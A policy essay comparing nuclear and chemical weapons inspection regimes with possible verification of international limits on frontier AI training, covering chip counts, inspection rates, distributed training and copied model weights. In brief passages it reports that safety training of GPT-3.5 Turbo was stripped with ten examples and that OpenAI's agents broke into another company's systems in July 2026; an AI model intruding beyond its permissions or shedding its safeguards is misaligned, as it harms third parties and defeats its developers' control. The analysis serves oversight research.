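The United States and China would need a different incentive: knowing what the other is doing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. If this is right, neither government needs to be offered chips or money to join. But each would still want proof that the other was complying, and a government that expected a lasting advantage from being first would not see restraint as rational.

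### Three ways to organize inspectors

IAEA inspectors are international civil servants who visit a state's plants to check its declaration. Other staff in Vienna combine the results with satellite images and other information, and the director general reports to the 35-member Board of Governors. Findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda when they come from an international agency instead of a rival government. A state can still influence who inspects it by rejecting individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several experienced ones.

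Argentina and Brazil chose to inspect each other. Both had run secret enrichment programs, and their presidents began to build trust in the 1980s by visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991, before either had joined the NPT, the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country declares its nuclear material to ABACC's small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro. The agency borrows inspectors from each country's nuclear organizations and sends them to the other country's plants. A commission with two members from each country supervises the work. The IAEA inspects the same plants and reaches its own conclusions, though the two agencies share some equipment.

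Some disputes about secrecy remained under this arrangement. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges hidden behind panels at its Resende enrichment plant. The settlement let inspectors check the surrounding pipes and valves without seeing the centrifuges.

The United States and Russia used officials of the two governments. Under New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads. Every six months they exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers, each of which had its own identifying number. Each side could also make 18 short inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight elsewhere. An inspection of a missile base went roughly like this:

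1. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base they wanted to see.
2. The host stopped moving weapons there and told them how many warheads each missile carried.
3. The inspectors chose a missile.
4. The host opened its front section, with covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the objects underneath.

The inspectors learned whether the declared number was right without seeing the design of a warhead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that a commission of American and Russian officials oversaw this system and decided by consensus. It therefore could not overrule either country. Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

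| | IAEA | ABACC | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | International staff | Nationals of the other country, working for a joint agency | Officials of the other government |
| What they check | All nuclear material in peaceful use, and signs of undeclared activity | All nuclear material in both countries | Declared missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads |
| Inspections | Nearly 3,000 a year worldwide | Routine visits, often with the IAEA | Up to 18 a year by each side |
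| Who handles disputes | Board of 35 states | Commission of four, then the two governments | Joint commission, by consensus |

For two rivals, inspections like those under New START are probably the best starting point, because each government chooses its own experts and does not have to trust an outside body. Past arms control treaties also support this approach. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. All ten clauses that forbade interfering with the other side's monitoring by satellite and similar means were also in bilateral treaties.

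However, 18 visits would be less effective for data centers than for missiles. Suppose a country declares 200 large data centers and inspectors choose 18 at random. If the country is cheating at 20 of them, the inspectors have an 86 percent chance of visiting at least one of those 20. If it is cheating at only one, the chance is 9 percent. Missing a small violation mattered less under New START, because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of 1,550, whereas a single data center may be enough for a forbidden training run.

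To verify a ceiling on training, the two countries would also need continuous monitoring of large sites and somebody to examine the data. Daley suggests a jointly governed technical secretariat, which is closer to ABACC. The secretariat would compare narrowly defined records of chip use with the inventories and ask for access when they did not match. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, proposing human auditors inside American and Chinese frontier laboratories. It points out that most AI companies already monitor their own employees closely, so auditors would have plenty of evidence. But the auditors would also see the secrets that governments are reluctant to expose to any inspector.

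ABACC may be hard to copy at first. Argentina and Brazil were competitors, but their relations were already improving, and the IAEA gave other countries an independent check. The United States and China have much less trust to build on.

Mutual inspection becomes impractical with many states. Fifty states would form 1,225 pairs, and a company with data centers in 20 countries could face inspectors from all the other states. An international staff like the IAEA's therefore suits a wide agreement much better. Data from Andersson Sundén and colleagues support this only partly. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in just 47 percent of cases, but that was about ten times the rate in bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often.

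Hiring inspectors could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. ABACC avoids part of this problem by borrowing people who keep their regular jobs. In AI, though, an engineer who inspected a competitor's data center and then returned to their own company would be a serious risk to trade secrets.

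### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

When IAEA inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the state to explain it. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, the director general reports to the Board. The inspectors cannot penalize the state themselves, but the Board can find it in noncompliance by a simple majority, call on it to correct the problem, and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance and recommend that the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

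Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 allows the Board to act when the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, even without proof of one. A similar rule would be useful for AI because a company could delete its logs and then argue that nobody had proved a violation. Under that rule, the missing logs would be enough reason to report the state.

The process is slow. Iran's Natanz plant became public in August 2002. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In those 52 months, an AI developer could complete 17 consecutive forbidden training runs of 90 days each. The Board also reported Syria in 2011, over the reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, but Russia and China opposed any action and the Council took none.

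The veto would be a much bigger problem for AI, since both leading powers have one. The Council could punish a small state for hiding a data center, but not the United States or China. Neither could realistically expect the other to accept punishment by a different body, but each could respond in kind. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access. Governments could begin such measures within days, without first declaring the whole agreement over.

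Treaties that let a state demand a surprise inspection of another state rarely lead to one when the suspect has a powerful protector. Andersson Sundén and his colleagues propose that unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. False alarms would be a problem, because many legitimate activities also use power and chips in unusual ways.

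### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors can lose access in a crisis, as happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

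Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors had checked and sealed this material. Since the attacks, Iran has not told the agency how much survived or where it is (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of this kind of material within a month, but by early December 2026 it had not seen the stock for nearly 18 months.

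Diplomats tried to restore inspectors' access through both an agreement and sanctions. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement with Iran in September 2025. The IAEA reported that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany used the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to bring back earlier UN sanctions. The sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block them with a veto.

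An AI agreement could copy that procedure by making penalties automatic unless states voted to stop them. But the procedure has limits. Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions as invalid, and in September 2026 they vetoed the mandate of the panel of experts on Iran, according to a British government notice carried by Newsroom America.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, Iran and the United States signed an interim accord that opened 60 days of talks. Grossi said the accord required inspections, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them.

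In November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, Iranian state media, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

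The European Union maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. That is the stronger legal position, but it has not gained inspectors access to the tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA has proposed returning gradually.

Governments negotiating an AI agreement would notice that two states with advanced intelligence services bombed Iran's declared nuclear sites. Nobody has shown that the attackers needed the declarations to find the sites, and satellites can already locate the largest data centers. Still, a register of data centers with their coordinates, power connections and floor plans would make a good target list. India and Pakistan addressed this risk in an agreement signed in 1988, which bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations. Every January they exchange lists of the sites it covers. The United States and China could attach a similar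 promise to their declarations of data centers.

### Proposals for an AI agency

Belfield proposes to build an International AI Agency in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the new frontier models.
2. The institutes set up ways to share their results and test models together.
3. Governments use international AI summits to agree on common standards.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, at first by checking whether companies have published what they promised.
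5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centers.

Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote the technology and share its benefits. Chip controls would expand as the agency develops, from a registry of serial numbers to random audits and security features in the chips. Each phase is useful even if the next never happens, but this order has the disadvantage of leaving inspection until last.

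Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards rules were also limited, covering only research reactors and small power reactors. Governments founded the agency in 1957 but did not negotiate INFCIRC/153 until 1970 and 1971, about thirteen years later, and the Additional Protocol took another quarter of a century. Governments are unlikely to have that much time with AI. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall more than a millionfold in thirteen years, though that rate may not last that long.

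Belfield compares this plan with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organization, which would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise their airlines. Certifying jurisdictions would need far fewer international inspectors and would suit an industry with many companies. But it would depend on each government to inspect its own companies honestly, and rival states doubt that the others would do so.

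Andersson Sundén and his colleagues would rather create a new organization than have the IAEA inspect AI data centers. They would model it on the Chemical Weapons Convention's enforcement body, which has long experience with private industry. The new organization would continuously collect data on power use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the law and policy website Just Security in November 2026, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Because such a model covers deployment, it could address risks that a chip inventory misses. Auditors would also have to examine companies' decisions and tests as well as their chips.

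### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI by then, but not about inspections. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 column *The AI arms race has a new front*.

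US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, that no written statement from the talks included this. Inspectors could not check such a promise by counting chips, and any other check would be hard. The incident channel is more practical. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

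On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The announcement by the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and many states that have no frontier AI companies.

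The independent checks are the part closest to nuclear safeguards. The wording could mean foreign inspectors in data centers, but a government could also satisfy it by having a domestic auditor review a company's safety tests.

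## Whether chips are enough like nuclear material for the model to work

Governments that call for independent checks on AI have not settled whether inspectors should concentrate on chips. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. The danger passes through a physical input.
2. That input is scarce, and few producers make it.
3. Inspectors can tell it apart from harmless goods.
4. Its holders are few enough to inspect.
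5. Whoever controls the input controls the product.

All five hold fairly well for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. For chips, some hold much better than others.

### The danger and the physical input

No state can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Security researchers Afina and Lewis (2023) call this a physical bottleneck in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London research institute Chatham House. They see nothing like it in AI, which they regard as essentially software, though they accept that training a model can take heavy investment and very powerful computers.

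Chip inspectors would watch training. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations occupies about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Misusing an existing model takes far less computing power. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Chips are therefore a bottleneck for new frontier models, but not for every danger from AI.

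Whether that is enough depends on which danger an agreement should prevent. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nonproliferation researcher Stewart (2023) argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He concluded from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a short summary of much the same argument, recommends identifying specific paths to catastrophe before designing controls.

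In 2023, Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk, and they thought the subject drew attention away from harm AI was already doing to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups. There is more evidence now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which showed that AI can do serious things its developer did not intend. The incident was far from a threat to humanity, and governments disagree about how great the danger is. Stewart's point about consensus remains a good reason to doubt that states will sign an agreement, but it does not show that inspectors could not verify one.

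Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, raise a different problem in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even one crude bomb changes how other states treat it. AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. A training run slightly above a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would produce a model only slightly better than a legal one, so the ceiling does not mark a natural boundary. But small violations would also matter less, so inspectors could accept a larger margin of error.

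Horowitz and Kahn make an exception for superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Much of the disagreement about the nuclear comparison is about this possibility, because a state that expected a rival to gain a permanent lead would have the same reason to want inspections as one that feared a rival's first bomb.

They also suggested that chips might stop being the main constraint if larger and larger training runs brought little improvement. There was no sign of this by late 2026. OpenAI's pretraining results were improving faster than before, apparently partly because of more computing power.

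### Scarcity and the number of producers

Uranium is not rare, and about fifteen countries mine it. Enrichment or reprocessing is the scarce step, and fewer than twenty states have enrichment plants. Advanced chips come from even fewer places. Baker describes the chip supply chain as highly concentrated and the nuclear one as relatively decentralized. In 2023, the four manufacturers Baker checked (TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC) each reported fewer than 20 modern factories.

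Ownership is concentrated too. According to 2025 Epoch AI data that Gomes cites, about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common type of AI chip.) Another study he cites found that only 30 countries hosted public cloud sites with GPUs.

Horowitz and Kahn reply that this concentration is temporary. Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and chips slightly behind the best are already spreading. Smugglers have also moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get.

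Chip production will probably become less concentrated, but an inspection system can survive that. The United States supplied most of the enriched uranium for Western reactors until the 1970s, when European companies and the Soviet Union began to compete. Safeguards continued because the new producers accepted inspection. Japan, Germany and Brazil enrich uranium today under IAEA inspection. The description of a supplier cartel fits export controls better than safeguards, because safeguards depend on inspectors knowing where the material is, not on suppliers being able to refuse to supply it.

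An AI agreement needs every state that makes advanced chips to take part. If Chinese factories produced a third of the world's AI chips and China stayed out, inspectors elsewhere would miss a third of new production even if their counts were perfect. A state that joined and cheated would find an advanced chip factory harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. A chip factory costs more than $10 billion and needs machines from a handful of suppliers, whereas Iran fitted its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain.

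"Scarce" also means something different for chips. The world's stock of plutonium changes slowly, but AI chips are a commercial product whose stock may have more than tripled during 2026. An inspectors' register that was complete in January could omit most of the world's computing power by December if nobody updated it.

### Telling AI chips apart from other processors

Enrichment gives nuclear inspectors a physical test. Uranium with 4 percent uranium-235 can fuel a reactor but cannot explode in a bomb, while uranium with 90 percent can explode. An instrument can measure the difference in minutes, and the result does not depend on the owner's intentions.

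Measuring a chip cannot show whether it is dangerous, because the same H100 can switch within a day from running a weather model to rendering film scenes to training a frontier model. Horowitz and Kahn consider this generality the first major difference from nuclear technology, which provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy and has few other uses of comparable importance. Afina and Lewis call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because companies design it for mass use.

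An agreement could define AI chips by their speed, but gaming graphics cards make it hard to choose a cutoff. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, has roughly a sixth of an H100's speed for AI training. For the price of one H100, a buyer could get 19 of these cards, which together have about three times its rated speed. People buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year, though most are slower than this one.

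The United States has already tried to set such a threshold for chips. Its October 2023 export rule gave each chip a score, calculated by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, and the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. Nvidia soon introduced a version for China that was about a tenth slower and scored below the limit. Nuclear safeguards don't face this kind of redesign, because nobody can make uranium-235 less fissile.

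Gaming cards are much worse than their speed suggests when many have to work together. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its server. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is limited to about 64 gigabytes per second and has less than a third of the H100's memory. So inspectors would do better to look at clusters than at single chips. Thousands of processors with fast links are useful for training a large model, but even a million gaming cards would not be if they were spread across separate homes.

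Inspectors can recognize this, but it is a weaker test than enrichment. Film studios and weather services also use large clusters, and an operator can change the cabling in days, whereas enriching uranium takes months and leaves evidence of how far the process went.

Defenders of the model answer that centrifuges also have both peaceful and military uses, a similarity Baker lists between the two fields. This answer works only if inspectors can also monitor what a data center produces, and the methods for doing that are still mostly designs.

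The many uses of chips also affect how much a rule would cost. A chip inventory would let weather services and film studios run any computation they liked. A halt would cost more because it would forbid work that companies expect to be very profitable, though it would still allow most uses of the chips.

### How many holders inspectors would face

The IAEA says it applied safeguards at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, the whole agency has a budget of 384 million euros and about 2,500 staff, including 350 inspectors. Roughly 160 million euros of the budget goes to verification each year, enough to buy about 6,000 H100s at the 2025 price.

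No public register lists all the large AI data centers, but the world's stock of chips limits how many there can be. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, at most 500 sites can have 100,000 or more.

| Smallest site that inspectors visit, in H100-equivalents | Largest possible number of sites |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 16 | 3.1 million |

The real numbers must be lower because a few sites are enormous. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Colossus 2 alone holds more than a million H100-equivalents. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents probably number in the low thousands at most, which is comparable to the number of places the IAEA already inspects. At MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, the system would have to cover far more sites than any nuclear inspection system does.

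Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, mentioned the large number of AI users as an obstacle in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). But users don't hold the chips, so inspectors who only count chips can deal with the operator alone. The example data center in State Y has 3,100 customers but one operator. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would also need to know about the customers.

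Digital Watch adds that private companies dominate AI. This difference is smaller than it seems, because private companies also own many nuclear power plants, and states are accountable to the IAEA for those plants.

#### Baker's comparison with today's figures

In 2023 Baker compared the direct burden of inspecting chips with the burden states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The three measures were the number of inspections, the number of items inspectors examine, and the share of world economic output lost while facilities stop work.

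For nuclear safeguards, Baker counted 2,900 inspections a year. Inspectors verified 25,000 seals, and Baker assumed that they also examined 250 items at each of 560 facilities, which adds 140,000 items. Baker also assumed that inspections stopped each nuclear plant for two days a year. Since sales of nuclear energy make up 0.4 percent of world output, the lost output is about 0.002 percent of the world total.

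For AI, Baker assumed that checking one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. Baker also assumed that AI chips produced the whole world's output, an extreme assumption meant to make the estimated cost as high as possible.

The last column repeats the calculation with 50 million chips instead of Baker's 2.5 billion and assumes that AI computing produces 1 percent of world output, which is still generous.

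| Measure, per year | IAEA | Baker's estimate for AI | AI with late-2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2,900 | 100 to 1,000 large data centers to visit | Up to 5,000, with one visit to each site above 10,000 chips |
| Items examined | 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 | 1,150 to 11,500 |
| World output lost | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.00006% |

Counting chips now looks like much less work than Baker expected. At ten minutes each, 11,500 checks would take a team about 240 working days. If inspectors repeated the sample every month to catch short training runs, they would make 138,000 checks, and the lost output would rise to about 0.0008 percent. Both numbers would still be below the nuclear figures.

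The number of visits needed, by contrast, has risen. Baker's figure of 100 to 1,000 covered large data centers of every kind, and the industry has grown a great deal since. Monthly visits to only 500 sites would mean 6,000 a year, twice the number the IAEA makes. Travel would account for much of the cost.

Baker warned that these estimates were extremely rough, and they leave out the cost of the new equipment needed at every large site to check what chips are used for. One system's designers hope to keep its cost to 1 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors. At the H100's price, 50 million chips would cost about $1.5 trillion, or perhaps half that with newer chips that offer more computing power per dollar. One percent of the lower figure is about $7.5 billion, some 40 times what the IAEA spends on verification in a year. An agency funded by governments probably could not afford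 that, though the AI industry could.

### Training spread over many sites

These estimates assume that a large training run needs a large site. In ordinary training, chips exchange their results after every step, and a step may take ten seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange between two sites would take 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

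In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then the groups combine their changes. In tests with eight groups and small models, the method worked as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. At ten seconds each, 500 steps take 83 minutes, which leaves enough time for a 27-minute transfer or one twice as long.

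In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights this way, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>. It showed that the approach works over ordinary internet connections, but not whether it would work as well with a trillion weights and a hundred sites.

Each site has to hold a full copy of the model with this method, which limits how finely a developer can split a run. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so each site needs at least 200 of them. The 32,000 chips for a 90-day run could sit in 160 buildings, each drawing about 280 kilowatts, and satellites would have little chance of finding any of them. Chips with more memory, or methods that split the model itself across sites,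 would allow even smaller sites.

If 200 chips are enough for a site to matter, the world could have as many as 250,000 such sites instead of 5,000, which badly weakens the premise about the number of holders. Inspectors could sample the declared sites, but they could not visit each one even once a year.

Smaller sites weaken the premise about scarcity less. A developer would still need 32,000 advanced chips and would have to buy them from the same few suppliers. Gaming cards would still be a poor substitute, because it would take nearly 700 of them to hold one copy of the model, and they would have to exchange data constantly over slow links. Sales records therefore become more important as sites get smaller and harder to spot.

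Spreading a run out also creates evidence in the form of network traffic. A site that sends 2 terabytes every 83 minutes averages about 3.2 gigabits per second for three months. A device on the outside connection of a declared data center could record this traffic. An internet provider might notice it coming from an undeclared one, though compression would reduce the volume and encryption would make it look like any other large transfer.

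The sites could also be in several countries. Daley notes that even a US-China agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services and capacity for distributed training. If 40 of the 160 buildings were in countries outside the agreement, inspectors could see at most three-quarters of the run.

### Copying the finished model

A nuclear weapon contains the material that inspectors track. A state that wants a second bomb needs another 8 kg of plutonium, and when a bomb explodes the plutonium is gone. Controlling the material therefore limits how many weapons can exist.

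A trained AI model is a file, separate from the chips that trained it, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, but they think the comparison fails here because nobody can contain a model after its release.

Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fits in the memory of 25 H100s, or four ordinary servers. If the owner compresses each weight to half a byte, the model fits in one eight-chip server, which costs about $250,000. A group could easily buy that server even if it could never assemble the 32,000 chips for training.

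By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free programs let people run compressed versions on home computers. The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, there is no small set of companies or machines left to control.

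Nuclear designs pose a similar problem. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge plans to several countries, and Libya also received drawings of a bomb. Safeguards offered no way to recall those documents. But Libya had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its program in 2003, because it needed a working plant as well as the plans. A stolen AI model, by contrast, works as soon as the thief loads it onto a server.

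One reply that defenders of chip controls can make is that large-scale use still takes many chips. If one eight-chip server handles 100 tasks at a time, a million simultaneous tasks require 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. A thief with a single server could attack a company's network, but could not replace a country's workforce or run a research program with a million AI scientists. Chip controls help less against dangers that require few chips, since one copy of a model might be enough to help somebody make a biological weapon.

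The other reply is to act before a model is released. Belfield suggests that national rules could require risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centers are used, along with "release gate regulation", a check before a developer makes a model available. Such a rule depends on finding the training run in time and protecting the model file from theft, which are very different tasks from counting chips.

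Controlling chips can limit who trains new frontier models, but it can't limit who uses existing models once their weights are public. For example, an agreement that began in 2027 could not restrict the use of models that anyone could download in 2026.

### What the critics would do instead

Most of the critics favor some form of international oversight of AI. Afina and Lewis would borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, which releases products in stages after tests and audits, and from the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food. Internationally, they propose a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments. They also mention the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise its radio rules and could perhaps update rules for a fast-moving technology in the same way.

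Horowitz and Kahn also prefer standard-setting bodies, such as the agencies for aviation and telecommunications. They worry that pursuing an IAEA for AI would take time and effort away from more practical work.

These models work better for unsafe products than for secret projects. A drug company applies for approval because it wants to sell the drug, so the regulator rarely has to search for hidden laboratories. A state that trained a military AI system in secret would not apply to anyone. Enforcing a ceiling or a halt would still require someone to look for violations, and the institutions the critics prefer have little experience of that.

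Kozyulin made the most direct objection, that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically "practically impossible". He said the most advanced work may be secret, and the technology spreads quickly and can be built into many systems. He also expected the Pentagon's position to matter, since the US military understands how hard AI is to control. His objection is convincing against a ban on AI in general, but much weaker against a register of data centers with more than 10,000 chips, which would not affect most AI systems.

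Baker reaches "qualified optimism" by examining the objections that states raised to nuclear inspections, such as spying, cost and the lack of legal authority, rather than how closely chips resemble uranium. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each problem would be no worse for AI than it was in at least one nuclear agreement that worked. For example, the Soviet Union and the United States told each other where their missile bases were, which was surely as sensitive as the address of a data center.

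To prepare, researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems for nonproliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and nuclear tests, though the weaker systems before them did fail.

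Baker's conclusion covers only training that takes very large numbers of specialized chips. Baker also concedes that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify how someone uses software, so they have no record of success at that task. Baker did most of the work on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, shortly before the company's leaders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence. Baker states that the paper's views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

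Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear weapons agreements rested on parity, because each side could destroy the other and neither expected to escape this. An AI race might offer no such basis for restraint. On this view, negotiators can learn from the IAEA how to sample, seal and protect secrets, but they cannot assume that the bargain behind the NPT would appeal to anyone. This answers much of the criticism, since the strongest points made by Stewart and by Horowitz and Kahn concern the bargain. Copied weights remain a problem, however, because they would weaken the methods even between states that wanted them to work.

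### The Chemical Weapons Convention as an alternative

Chemicals resemble chips more than uranium does in that thousands of ordinary companies make them, and a few of those chemicals can kill. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets the chemical industry keep operating. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections in its 193 member states.

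Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. A similar definition would suit chips, since no physical property separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

For routine inspections, the Convention sorts chemicals and plants into tiers. The last column suggests what might correspond to each.

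| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research | None, since no chip is as plainly military as sarin |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients for weapons with limited commercial use | Declaration above low thresholds, with inspections according to risk | The largest clusters with fast links |
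| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, which is also used to make plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, with random inspections | Ordinary AI data centers |
| Other organic chemical plants | Factories for solvents or dyes | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year, with random inspections | Large clusters of gaming or general-purpose processors |

The OPCW can inspect nearly 5,000 industrial sites and visits about 240 in a normal year. For the two lower tiers, a computer program chooses sites at random, weighted by geography and by how easily a plant could make weapons. Each state's yearly limit for these inspections is three plus 5 percent of its number of sites, or 20 if that is lower. Companies get five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts a day.

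The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach suits widely traded goods better than nuclear safeguards do. Inspectors do not have to account for every kilogram of solvent, and small companies face little disruption. A similar system for AI could cover several thousand data centers with a modest staff. Unlike the NPT, the Convention also applies the same rules to the United States, China and every other member.

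The low rate of chemical inspections would be a serious weakness for AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 declared data centers and receives the maximum of 20 visits a year, with each site equally likely to be chosen. Each site then has a 2 percent chance of a visit in any year. If a forbidden training run there lasts 90 days, the chance of a visit during the run is only about 0.5 percent. Such low odds are less of a problem for chemical weapons because an army usually needs many tonnes of an agent, and producing that much takes more equipment, people and time. Chemical inspectors can also take samples afterward, while a chip keeps no trace of the run.

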